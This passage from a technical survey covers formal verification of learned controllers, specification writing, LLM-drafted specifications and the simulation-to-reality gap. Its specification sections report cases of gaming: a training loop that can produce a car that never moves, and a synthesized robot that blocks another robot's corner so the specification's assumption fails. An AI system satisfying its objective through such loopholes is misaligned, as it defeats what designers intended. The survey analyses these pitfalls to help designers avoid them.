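The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest lattice network has 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only a single pixel change, so the verifier has to consider only a tiny part of the input space. A proof for one such problem doesn't show that the classifier recognises anything correctly in general.

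The choice of problems also strongly affects the share that tools can solve. The team behind α,β-CROWN, one of the competing tools, designed the vision-transformer problems. They kept only images for which a falsifier with 1,000 restarts found no counterexample and a simple bounding method found no proof. The team also limited the networks to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify.

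Some of the other problems are probably much easier. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a counterexample, tries two ways of bounding the network without splitting, and then stops. It finished ninth, ahead of four other tools, though none of those four attempted every group of problems.

α,β-CROWN won. Second place went to vibecheck, whose code Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code wrote over two months, under the direction of a team at Stony Brook University. AI may therefore make verifiers much cheaper to build, although it can't remove the worst-case cost of running them.

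These problems concern networks in isolation. A separate competition covers controllers in a closed loop, with much smaller networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an edition with four tools and 12 tasks. The cruise controller has five layers of 20 neurons, and the tools have to rule out a collision over 5 seconds. For a simple car, the starting position may vary by only 5 centimetres in each direction. Sasaki and colleagues still call reasoning about networks inside physical systems a key challenge.

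### Training for provability costs accuracy

Certified training makes proofs easier, but it makes image classifiers much less accurate. *Certified Training: Small Boxes are All You Need* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2023) tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training can reach well over 95% accuracy on these images.

When the guarantee had to cover changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel, the network classified about 79% of the unchanged images correctly and had a proof for about 63%. With changes of up to 8/255, which are still hard to see, these figures fell to about 52% and 35%.

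Certified training seems to do less harm to controllers with a few inputs. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, it enlarged the certified region for a six-variable drone and sped up the proof.

Some of the difficulty comes from the bounds themselves. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the range of each quantity. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that this method can't prove. They also proved that, for some sets of well-separated points, the method can't show that any network with a single hidden layer classifies them robustly.

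The three-point theorem shows that for any given network, there is a specification that cannot be proved using intervals alone. A designer starts with the specification, so she may still be able to find a network that suits it. The theorem also doesn't cover verifiers that use sloped linear bounds or split the input space. But it does suggest that training with intervals alone has a limit that more computing power won't remove.

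### Controllers written as short programs

A designer can also avoid much of the cost by not using an ordinary neural network. Wang and Zhu trained controllers that are short programs. For the oscillator, with state variables x₁ and x₂, the initial program was:

if 28.33x₁ + 4.23x₂ + 4.16 ≥ 0

then 6.79x₁ − 8.56x₂ + 0.35

else 11.01x₁ − 13.50x₂ + 8.71

The "else" formula steers the oscillator away from the obstacle, and the "then" formula takes it to the target. Training sets the nine numbers, so this is still a learned component, but a verifier has far less to analyse. (To keep the program smooth, the method blends the two formulas near the dividing line.)

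When a proof fails, the tool VEL measures the violation, which is how far the verifier's sets extend beyond the target or into the unsafe region. It then shifts the program's parameters slightly in a random direction and in the opposite one, measures the violation after each shift, and moves the parameters in the direction that reduces it. If the violation reaches zero, the proof succeeds. VEL therefore reduces real failures and approximation errors together, without having to distinguish them.

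VEL found a provably correct program for all 14 tasks, and in seven of them the first program passed without repair. The table compares verification times for some of the final programs with those for neural controllers on the same tasks.

| Task | Short program | Neural network, with ReachNN* | Neural network, with Verisig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 1.7 seconds | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cruise control | 5.6 seconds | Unknown | 1,512 seconds |
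| Cart and pole | 9 seconds | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cart on a spring | 3.7 seconds | Unknown | 83 seconds |
| Car climbing a steep hill | 233 seconds | Not applicable | 52 seconds |

Newer verifiers would probably narrow the gap. The programs also work only because each task has a few meaningful inputs, such as position and speed. A handful of linear formulas could not find a pedestrian in a camera image.

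### One action for a whole box of states

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) keeps the neural network but changes its input. It divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the bounds of the current box instead of the exact state, so the network must choose the same action everywhere in that box. A verifier can then run the network once per box without analysing its neurons.

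Take the car that must climb a steep hill. Suppose its position p is between 0 and 0.2, its speed v is between 0 and 0.02, and the network chooses a push of 0.001. The equations of motion are

next p = p + v

next v = v + 0.001 − 0.0025 cos(3p)

The next position is therefore between 0 and 0.22, and the next speed between −0.0015 and about 0.019. The verifier draws an arrow from the current box to every box that overlaps these ranges. Repeating this gives a finite map of everything the car might do, and a model checker can test the map against a temporal-logic specification.

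If the check fails, Trainify halves the boxes where the failure occurred and trains the network again. It cuts the boxes only along the variables that the specification mentions, because cutting along every variable would quickly produce too many boxes.

Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on 16 combinations of network and specification across six control tasks, and it proved all 16. For ordinary networks on the same tasks, Verisig 2.0 proved 8, returned "unknown" for 2, and couldn't express the other 6. Network size hardly affected Trainify's running time. When they increased the hill-climbing network from 16 neurons per layer to 200, Verisig's time rose from 46 seconds to more than an hour, while Trainify's rose from 27 seconds to 29.

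The number of boxes matters much more. Verifying the cart and pole, with four state variables, took Trainify about 54 minutes per round. Some of the failures it finds may be false, since a box can contain states the system never reaches. Trainify doesn't check for this, so it may need extra rounds of training and verification. However, Jin and colleagues say the finer boxes also make the trained controllers perform better.

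### Repairing a controller one cell at a time

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., November 2026) presents ReachECO, which replaces retraining with small patches. The controllers learn by gradient descent, like neural networks, and are then converted without approximation into digital circuits. Each circuit compares each input with a set of thresholds and passes the results through small lookup tables. The thresholds divide the state space into cells, and the controller takes a single action throughout each cell.

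A repair goes like this:

1. The verifier starts with boxes that cover all the permitted starting states and computes where the controller could take them, step by step. It also covers the motion between steps.
2. If a box could lead to an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for another action that is safe from that box.
3. If no action works, the mistake happened earlier. ReachECO goes back one step and looks for an action there, which must now keep the system safe for one step longer. It continues backwards until it finds a solution or reaches the start.
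4. It records every safe choice it found, not only one, because repairs for different failures may need different actions in the same cell.
5. A solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the recorded requirements and stays close to the original controller. If the requirements conflict, ReachECO goes back further or drops some of the older ones.
6. The verifier starts again from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

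In the cruise-control task, for example, a car approaches another, and full braking reduces the closing speed by 10 metres per second in each 0.1-second step. At a closing speed of 50 metres per second, the car needs 12.5 metres to avoid a collision. Suppose the controller doesn't brake, and the verifier finds that the car will crash from 5 metres away. Braking at 5 metres is too late, and so is braking one step earlier, at 10 metres. The controller therefore needs to change what it does one step before that, at 15 metres.

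The procedure ends when the controller has passed for a chosen number of steps, or when the reachable set stops growing, which proves safety for all time. It can also end with "unknown". The final patch is a small extra circuit that detects the repaired cells and adds a stored correction to the controller's output. Outside those cells, the controller behaves exactly as before.

Kresse and colleagues proved that any controller ReachECO returns as safe is safe in the model. They also proved that the procedure stops, provided that the solver always finds a joint repair when there is one. It stops because there are finitely many cells and actions, and each new requirement rules out the controller that has just failed. However, the number of possible controllers is far too large to give a useful time limit, and the procedure may stop by returning "unknown". Still, this is more than anyone has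 proved for retraining a neural network in general.

A third theorem guarantees that ReachECO will find a safe controller if it tries every available action and some controller on the same cells would pass the verifier's checks. Kresse and colleagues call trying every action "largely aspirational", because there are usually too many.

The table gives the results for the three test tasks. The times include both repair and verification.

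| Task | State variables | Controllers | Cells changed | Time | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2 | 5 | 153 on average | 19 seconds on average | The car never hits the one in front |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 3 | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 15, 23 and 65 minutes | The craft keeps to its speed limit until it docks |
| Car with two obstacles | 4 | 1 | 39 | 42 seconds | The car avoids both obstacles on its way to the goal |

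Before repair, the cruise controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of sampled runs. After repair, each controller completed 1,000 runs without a crash, as the proof implies. Fine-tuning a neural controller on the same task never removed all the failures.

Kresse and colleagues also compared ReachECO with retraining in a loop with a verifier, after giving both methods the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable. For the same type of controller, retraining took 25 seconds and changed the controller's action in 97% of states, while ReachECO took 2 seconds and changed it in 8%.

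The docking result is probably the most impressive. No tool in the 2025 closed-loop competition could certify the full set of starting states for 40 steps. ReachECO certified a larger set for more than 850 steps, until every possible run had docked. But these results are for different controllers, and the cell-based ones are much easier to verify.

The original controller for the car with two obstacles had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier rejected it at the third step. Kresse and colleagues couldn't tell whether the sampling had missed rare crashes or the verifier's sets were too large. Changing 39 cells was enough for a proof, so they didn't need to know which.

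The backward search can require a lot of computation. Some failures in the cruise-control task required going back at least 11 steps. With 11 possible actions at each step, there are about 285 billion possible 11-step sequences. Considering only full braking as an alternative made the search manageable, and the spacecraft search used a backup controller's suggestions. In both cases, people already knew roughly what a safe action would look like.

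The patches are not always small as circuits, either. The one with 3,309 cells nearly doubled the size of its controller.

The main limitation is that the method still depends on having few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues call higher dimensions the most important future challenge. The docking controllers use 161 thresholds for each of four variables, which makes about 690 million cells. ReachECO needs to examine only the cells that the system might enter, but twelve variables with 161 thresholds each would make more than 10^26 cells in total.

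## Can anyone write down what a learned component must do?

The controllers in the last section had specifications of a line or two, because they receive speeds and distances as numbers. A pedestrian detector receives an image, which is a long list of brightness values. Its specification would have to begin "if the image contains a pedestrian", and nobody has a formula for checking that condition from the brightness values. The formula would have to cover pedestrians who are sitting in a wheelchair, carrying a wardrobe or standing half hidden behind a van.

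Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, call a formal specification for a detection task very hard, if not impossible, to write. A hand-written detector would have the same problem, so the difficulty isn't specific to neural networks. If we had such a specification, we could probably use it as the detector.

Machine learning gets around this with labelled examples. People mark the pedestrians in a large set of images, and these labels are the training program's only definition of a pedestrian. The labels don't specify the right answer for any other image, so a verifier has nothing to prove about those images.

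### Specify the car instead

The proposal in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* is to specify the whole car and not the detector. For automatic braking, Seshia and colleagues write:

G (the car is moving ⇒ dist > Δ)

A car's specification can require that, whenever the car is moving, the nearest object is more than Δ away. This formula refers to distance, not pixels, and in a simulation the program that placed the objects can supply that distance. But the simulator's designers still define what counts as a pedestrian when they decide which people it can draw.

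The formula also has a loophole, because a car that never moves satisfies it. Suppose an obstacle stands 50 metres ahead and Δ is 2 metres, so the robustness value is the smallest gap minus 2. A car that stops 5 metres from the obstacle scores 3, while a car that stays parked scores 48.

A counterexample-guided loop can gradually produce a car that never moves. The formula forbids braking too late but not braking too early, so every failure the falsifier finds is a case of late braking. After enough rounds the network may brake for shadows, and eventually it may not set off at all. The falsifier then finds no failures, and a verifier can easily prove the formula.

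A bad specification does more damage inside the training loop than in a final test. A gap in the specification lets some faults pass a final test, but inside the loop, training pushes the design toward the faults that the specification misses.

To rule out the parked car, we can add a second requirement, that the car must travel at least 40 metres within a minute:

G (the car is moving ⇒ dist > 2) and F[0,60] (travelled ≥ 40)

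The robustness value of the whole formula is the smaller of the two parts.

| What the car does | Safety | Progress | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 48 | −40 | −40 |
| Stops 5 metres short | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Stops 6 metres short | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second | −2 | 10 | −2 |

The parked car now fails. But if the obstacle is only 30 metres ahead and never leaves, every car fails, including a perfect one. The falsifier will keep returning this situation, and retraining cannot fix it. The designer therefore has to allow for a blocked road, for instance by requiring progress only if the road ahead eventually clears.

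### A system that breaks its own assumption

That condition creates another loophole, because the car may be able to stop the road from clearing. If it halts in the middle of a junction and holds up the traffic it is waiting for, the assumption is false and the car no longer has to make progress.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show this in a maze of six cells. A robot has to keep visiting two opposite corners while a second robot is in the way. The specification assumes that the second robot will keep visiting the other two corners, so it must move aside from time to time. A sensible strategy is to wait for it to pass.

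The synthesis tool slugs found another strategy. Once the second robot has moved out of the way, the first robot drives into one of the corners the second robot needs and stays there forever. The second robot can no longer do what the specification assumed, so the first robot has met its specification without doing its job. The strategy is correct by construction, and Majumdar and his co-authors write that synthesis tools regularly produce strategies like it.

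Their remedy adds a requirement that, at every point, the environment can still fulfill its assumption. Their algorithm enforces this, and its worst-case running time grows at the same rate as the usual method's. The algorithm works for finite models like the maze.

The requirement is harder to use with a falsifier. Whether the second robot could still have reached its corner depends on runs that didn't happen, so a falsifier that scores one run at a time would miss a violation. Majumdar and colleagues also point out that no additional temporal-logic formula of the usual kind can express the requirement.

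### Trading safety against progress

Engineers who train a car by trial and error usually write a reward function instead of a formula. The function gives points for progress and deducts them for collisions, and the learner tries to maximize its points. A parked car gets few points, so this loophole is easy to close. But the designer now has to decide how many points to deduct for a collision.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) surveyed 19 publications and examined ten of them closely. For nine reward functions, it could compare the scores of a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashes the higher score.

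They also calculated how often a car could crash before parking became the better choice. Suppose a one-kilometre trip earns 10 points, a crash halfway loses 90, and parking earns nothing. Driving and parking score the same on average when nine trips in ten succeed, since 0.9 × 10 = 0.1 × 90. That is nine full trips and one half trip per crash, or a crash every 9.5 kilometres. Any car that crashes less often than this earns more by driving.

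None of the nine reward functions set the bar as high as the driving of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The most cautious one would still have favoured driving with about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

Designers set small crash penalties because the car crashes constantly early in training, and with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves, until it reaches the value people want.

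Another option is to derive the reward from a formula. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* recommends quantitative logics, and a formula's robustness value could serve as the reward. But the translation can lose part of the meaning, because learners usually add up rewards over time, while the robustness of an "always" formula is the minimum over time. Suppose the safety margins at four moments are 10, 10, −1 and 10 in one run and 3, 3, 3 and 3 in another. The sums are 29 and 12, which rank the first run higher even though it contains a violation. The minimums are −1 and 3, which correctly rank the second run higher.

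Using the minimum as the reward avoids this mistake, but then a single moment determines the score of the whole run, so the learner gets little information about the rest. The score also depends on the units. If we measure progress in kilometres instead of metres, the parked car's shortfall shrinks from −40 to −0.04, so it still fails but looks like a near miss. It therefore seems sensible to use such numbers to guide training and keep the original formula for the final check.

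### What can we require of the detector itself?

A specification for the whole car doesn't define what the detector should be trained to output. Engineers can use it to work out which of the detector's mistakes could matter, as Dreossi and colleagues did for the braking system. But Seshia and colleagues say the resulting constraints only show where to look for counterexamples and don't specify the network. Certified training and component-by-component proofs need a more definite specification.

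One possibility is to specify only some aspects of the detector's behaviour. Their survey lists several properties of this kind:

- **Robustness:** a small change to the pixels doesn't change the answer.
- **Semantic invariance:** the answer stays the same when an object in the image moves or changes size.
- **Monotonicity:** a better input never gives a worse result. For example, a higher income, with all else equal, never turns a loan approval into a rejection.

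A detector that always answers "no pedestrian" is perfectly robust and invariant, so these properties have the same weakness as the braking formula.

Requiring robustness on every possible image even forces a detector to give the same answer for all of them. Suppose that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range must never change the answer. We can turn any image into any other in at most 128 such steps. The answer must stay the same at each step, so the detector must give the same answer for a crowded crossing and an empty road.

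For this reason, verifiers usually check robustness only around particular labelled images. The always-negative detector then fails on every image that shows a pedestrian. But the guarantee covers only a tiny region around each labelled image, and *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) criticises such specifications as overfitted to the data. It proposes using patterns of neuron activity in the trained network as specifications, which allows proofs over much larger regions of inputs. However, these patterns come partly from the network under test. If the network has learned to treat people in wheelchairs as background, images of them may never produce the "pedestrian" pattern, and the specification won't cover them.

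We could also describe changes in terms of the scene instead of the pixels. Seshia and colleagues call a network semantically robust if it gives similar outputs for images of similar scenes. Moving a pedestrian half a metre changes thousands of pixels but is a small change to the scene. This definition is closer to what people mean by robustness, but it needs a program that can draw realistic images of every relevant scene, and somebody still has to decide which scenes count as similar.

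*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) suggests using a second network, a reference network, in place of the missing definition. A specification might then require the driving network to slow down whenever the reference network detects a pedestrian. Regulators or testing bodies could supply these reference networks, and many manufacturers could use the same well-tested one. But the proof would show only that the two networks agree in the required way, so the specification would not require the driving network to slow down for a pedestrian the reference network missed.

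### Learning the specification from behaviour

Specification mining infers a formula from examples. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes methods that learn temporal-logic formulas from good behaviour, and sometimes from bad behaviour.

Suppose we infer Δ for the braking formula by watching human drivers. In three trips, the smallest gaps are 3.1, 2.4 and 1.8 metres. The strictest value that fits all three is just under 1.8. If a fourth driver passes a cyclist with a gap of 0.3 metres, Δ falls to just under 0.3, unless somebody labels that trip as bad. The mined formula describes what drivers did, which may differ from what they should have done.

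The result also depends on which formulas the program searches. If it searches only for rules that must always hold, it will never find that drivers are trying to reach a destination, so a parked car will satisfy every rule the program finds.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* recommends mining only to get a "likely specification" for testing a component. That seems reasonable, since a wrong formula used in testing leads to some false alarms and missed faults, whereas a proof based on it would be misleading.

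### Specifications drafted by language models

Many requirements are already written in ordinary language, and language models can translate them into statements that a verifier can check against code. Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, using 58 requirements for nine small aerospace programs from Lockheed Martin. Their tool, SpecVerify, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to translate each requirement.

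For 46 of the 58 requirements, or 79%, the result was logically equivalent to a property human experts had written. In four other cases the experts had not managed to write a property, so the rate was 85% where a comparison was possible. The model misunderstood two requirements and swapped the order of two others. In two more, it left out an assumption the experts had added.

One of the missing assumptions was that the aircraft weighs more than zero. The requirements document doesn't include this, presumably because its writers thought it too obvious. The experts also made mistakes. In one property, they accidentally connected part of the logic to a constant zero, so the check ignored inputs above 50.

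These error rates would probably be lower with a current model. But even with a 1% error rate, a system with 500 requirements would have about five wrong translations, and a verifier might prove that the system satisfies all five.

Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026) report a higher success rate in *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning*. Three language models wrote formal annotations for C programs, and the verifier proved between 83% and 95% of them. This rate measures whether the annotations are true of the code, not whether they express what anyone wanted, so even an empty statement such as "the result equals itself" would count as a success.

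*Specula* (Cheng, Su et al., 2026) goes further and works without a human translator or reviewer. It targets ordinary software in which many processes run at once, such as databases. AI agents read the code, its documentation and old bug reports, then write a simplified model of the program and a set of invariants, conditions that must hold in every state. Specula checks that recorded runs of the real program fit the model, and a model checker then searches the model for violations of the invariants. When it finds one, the agents try to reproduce it in the real program.

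A violation can mean that the program, the model or the invariant is wrong. Among the violations the agents tried to reproduce, 47.5% were real bugs, and 48.8% led to corrections of the model or the invariants. The agents revised invariants in 36 of the 48 systems they examined. One incorrect invariant, about backup links in a network, needed four revisions. So the first drafts of invariants were often wrong, but the loop corrected many of them and found 249 bugs. Developers have confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs the team reported.

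Specula can do this because it treats the code and documents as evidence of what the programmers intended. In the database MongoDB, the agents found that the usual rule about saving data to disk didn't apply. The revision history showed that the developers had deliberately chosen a weaker rule to make the database faster. A neural network's weights contain no such record, so if a detector ignores people in wheelchairs, we can't tell from its weights whether anybody intended that.

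Over 99% of the invariants the agents wrote forbid something bad, and under 1% require something good to happen eventually. Specula partly makes up for this by checking separately for deadlocks, in which a program gets stuck. In a learned controller, the same imbalance would favour a car that avoids harm by staying parked.

### Who checks what the formula means?

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) call specification a persistent bottleneck. They warn that a generated formula can be valid and still misrepresent the requirement, omit an important exception or add an unjustified assumption. They want engineers to treat such formulas as proposals and test them with consistency checks, experiments and human review. Beg and colleagues also propose recording which requirement each formal statement came from, so that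 experts can compare the two.

Programs can detect that two requirements contradict each other, or that a system that does nothing satisfies every requirement. But only people can say whether a formula matches what they wanted, and there is evidence that they are bad at judging this from the formula itself.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge specifications for a simple game of capture the flag. Participants had to decide whether a specification was valid (every plan that satisfied it would win), whether some plans that satisfied it could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

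Most of the errors were dangerous ones, in which participants missed that a specification allowed the team to lose. They misjudged such specifications more often than not. They were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but were especially prone to overconfidence.

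Most participants were not specialists, and engineers who know their own system well might do better. But Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that described formal specifications as understandable to people, and none had tested this on anyone but the authors.

People may find it easier to judge behaviour than formulas. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* relies on this when it compares a crash with a parked car, since almost everyone knows which is worse. Engineers could use such judgements before training by running the falsifier in reverse to search for runs that satisfy the specification by the widest possible margin, then showing those runs to people who know what the system is for. With the original braking formula, the parked car would be among the first results.

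## Does a guarantee proved on a model of the world hold in the world?

Every proof described so far covers only the behavior included in its environment model. The proof for Shi and colleagues' drone, for example, doesn't cover wind. The drone may well recover from a gust, but nobody has proved that it will.

Engineers who verify chips and device drivers have worked under this condition for decades. Chips and drivers exchange only a few signals with the outside world, so an engineer can let those signals take almost any value at any time and prove that the design is correct in every case. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* calls such a model of the outside world over-approximate, because it includes all the behaviour that can really occur and some that cannot. A design that is correct for everything in the model is therefore also correct for the real behaviour.

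### Other drivers

This approach works badly in traffic. Suppose a car must drive along a two-lane road without hitting anything. If the model lets oncoming cars do whatever physics allows, one of them can cross the centre line half a second before the two cars meet, and no controller can avoid the crash. As with the road that never clears, retraining can't remove this failure. Some failures a falsifier finds in such a model could really happen, while others are absurd, such as every oncoming driver swerving at once. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* predicts that models of this kind will produce so many false reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

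A proof is possible if we assume that oncoming cars stay in their lane, but it doesn't cover the driver who falls asleep or swerves around a cyclist. The assumption does further harm inside a training loop. The network is never trained on a car that strays, so nothing in training teaches it to keep away from the centre line.

Designers can use several methods to look for a model between these extremes. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) starts from a specification that no system can meet and shows how to compute a least restrictive assumption that makes it achievable. On the two-lane road, the assumption might be that oncoming cars don't cross the line when another car is near. Designers then know which assumption they are relying on, but not whether it is true.

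*Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that learns environment assumptions automatically. The paper reports a trade-off between soundness and informativeness. A very strict assumption is easier to prove sufficient, but it excludes many situations that the system could have handled.

Another option is to measure what drivers do. *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior* uses data to learn bounds that contain other drivers' actions with high probability. If the verifier then finds a failure within those bounds, the method uses that failure to refine them. The researchers tried this on recorded lane changes by human drivers. It seems a sensible compromise, though drivers may behave differently around an automated car than they did in the recordings.

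### From the simulator to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked how well simulated failures carry over to a real car. They built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California and used VerifAI to test Apollo, an open-source driving program, on that copy. In the test scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and then walks on. The specification requires the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart.

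The search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% violated the specification. The team picked seven cases and repeated them on the track, using a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to cases that failed | 10 | 1 |
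| Clearly safe | 5 | 0 |

In reality, 62.5% of the runs based on simulated failures were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy, and 93.3% of the runs based on simulated passes were safe. Random testing would probably have found far fewer real failures for the same effort, since it took eight people half a day just to set up the track.

These figures give much weaker support for a guarantee. If the 15 runs based on simulated passes are independent, one failure among them is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 28%. Simulated passes are also far more common than simulated failures. Of 1,000 simulated cases, about 20 would fail in simulation, and 12 or 13 of those would also fail on the track. If only 1.3% of the other 980 failed on the track, they would add just as many failures, and the falsifier would have reported none of them.

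In one case, the car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track. In another, five track runs with the same settings gave minimum distances from 3.4 to 14.4 metres.

Fremont and colleagues list several possible reasons why the simulated and real runs differed. Someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out, and GPS errors could shift the car's starting point. The simulated lidar produced fewer points than a real one, and Apollo ran on different computers in the two settings. To allow for the dummy's timing, the team measured the dummy's actual movements in several track runs and simulated them. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.

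A proof can still hold in reality despite such differences if it includes a large enough safety margin, as in Zhou and colleagues' work on lines of vehicles. In Fremont and colleagues' tests, the margin would have to cover the largest possible gap between the real car and the simulated one. They measured the gap with the Skorokhod metric, which gives the worst mismatch in position or timing over a whole run. It was between 5 and 11, in metres or seconds, in the four runs they could compare.

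Even with the smallest of these values, the simulated car would have to stay about 7.5 metres from the pedestrian to guarantee 2.5 metres in reality. It didn't stay that far away in any of the seven selected cases. Four measurements also can't establish a limit that holds for every run. The team concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

### Failures that exist on only one side

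*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) shows more clearly where such differences come from. The researchers used a small indoor car that had to follow a marked track and avoid obstacles. They tested a neural network that steers from camera images and a conventional program that finds obstacles with lidar, each in reality, in a simulator, and in two hybrid settings. In one hybrid, the real car moves but receives simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the software receives real sensor data with virtual objects added.

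The table gives the number of failed runs. A failure means hitting an obstacle or leaving the track.

| Task | Real car | Simulator | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, difficult obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar program, difficult obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

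An engineer relying on the simulator would have spent time repairing a camera network that already worked on the difficult course, then approved the same network for a room where it failed every time.

The simulated car also moved differently from the real one; for example, the radius of its left turns was about 45% too small. But perception mattered more. When the researchers gave the lidar program the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in the simulator and in reality.

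Mixed reality matched the real results best, but it needs a real car driving at real speed, so nobody could use it for a million runs. It also provides no equations for a verifier to use.

Evidence of this kind is rare. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. Only eight reported how often the system passed or failed its tests, or how often it had to give up control. Many more compared images or detection accuracy, but a more realistic image may not change what the car does, and a tiny timing error can determine whether it brakes in time. The review calls for collections of paired tests that count both false confidence, when a system passes in simulation and fails in reality, and false alarms, when the opposite happens.

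Company engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to simulate faithfully. They also described compressing networks before installing them in vehicles, then retesting them. A proof about the original network would not automatically apply to the compressed one.

Even a test track is a simplified model of the road. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) names this as the main drawback of testing on proving grounds. Results from a track with one dummy and no other traffic may not carry over to a busy junction.

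### Assumptions that a car can check

If engineers can't confirm their assumptions in advance, they can have the system check them as it runs. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) recommends this for software whose environment is not fixed until installation. Most research on robots still focuses on the design stage. Of the 181 papers that Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, 130 used model checking and 24 used verification at run time.

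Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, builds the check into the design. Instead of trying to describe all traffic, the designer analyses the car to find an assumption A that is sufficient for the specification φ:

A ⇒ φ

A should exclude as little as possible, and a run-time monitor must be able to check it quickly using the car's own sensors. A must also fail well before φ does, so that the car has time to react.

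In Seshia's example, an automated car drives at 20 metres per second past a lane of slow cars, any of which might pull out. The automated car needs 40 metres to stop. Lanes are 3 metres wide and cars 2 metres, so a car in the middle of the slow lane has to move 1 metre sideways to get in the automated car's way. Seshia concludes that the automated car is safe as long as the nearest car moves sideways at less than 1 metre per second and the next one at less than 0.5 metres per second. The other three cars are beyond the braking distance, so they can do anything. The monitor repeats this check every few milliseconds.

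Such assumptions are easy to get wrong, and the example contains an error. Seshia allows 2 seconds for stopping, but a car that brakes evenly from 20 metres per second to zero over 40 metres takes 4 seconds. A slow car near the far end of that distance could have almost 4 seconds to drift across, so its limit should be closer to 0.25 metres per second. Seshia calls the manual reasoning tedious and wants algorithms to do it.

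One such algorithm works for small finite models. If no controller can guarantee the specification, the synthesis program can compute all the ways the environment could force a violation, as a graph whose arrows are the environment's moves. The algorithm then chooses a set of arrows that cuts every path to a violation at least T steps before the violation occurs. It assumes that the environment never makes those moves. If the environment makes one, the monitor warns at least T steps before a violation could occur.

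Seshia applies this to a car that must keep a second car in view while a third may block its line of sight. The resulting assumption rules out three combinations of moves by the other two cars, and the driver gets a warning one step ahead. The method needs a road divided into squares, and it doesn't scale to large models.

The greater difficulty is that the monitor depends on sensors. Seshia's example assumes a perfect lidar. In the track test where the car hit the pedestrian dummy, Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. A monitor using the same detections would have found nothing wrong. Seshia argues that modelling sensors should be easier than modelling the world, because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments. That is plausible for noise and range, but less so for a neural network that interprets the sensor data.

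*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents a method for computing the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the rest of the system is safe. Proving that the network always satisfies this assumption is infeasible, so a monitor checks the outputs against it instead. The monitor has no access to the true state of the world, so it has to treat any sequence of outputs that doesn't guarantee safety as an error.

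### Guarantees from samples

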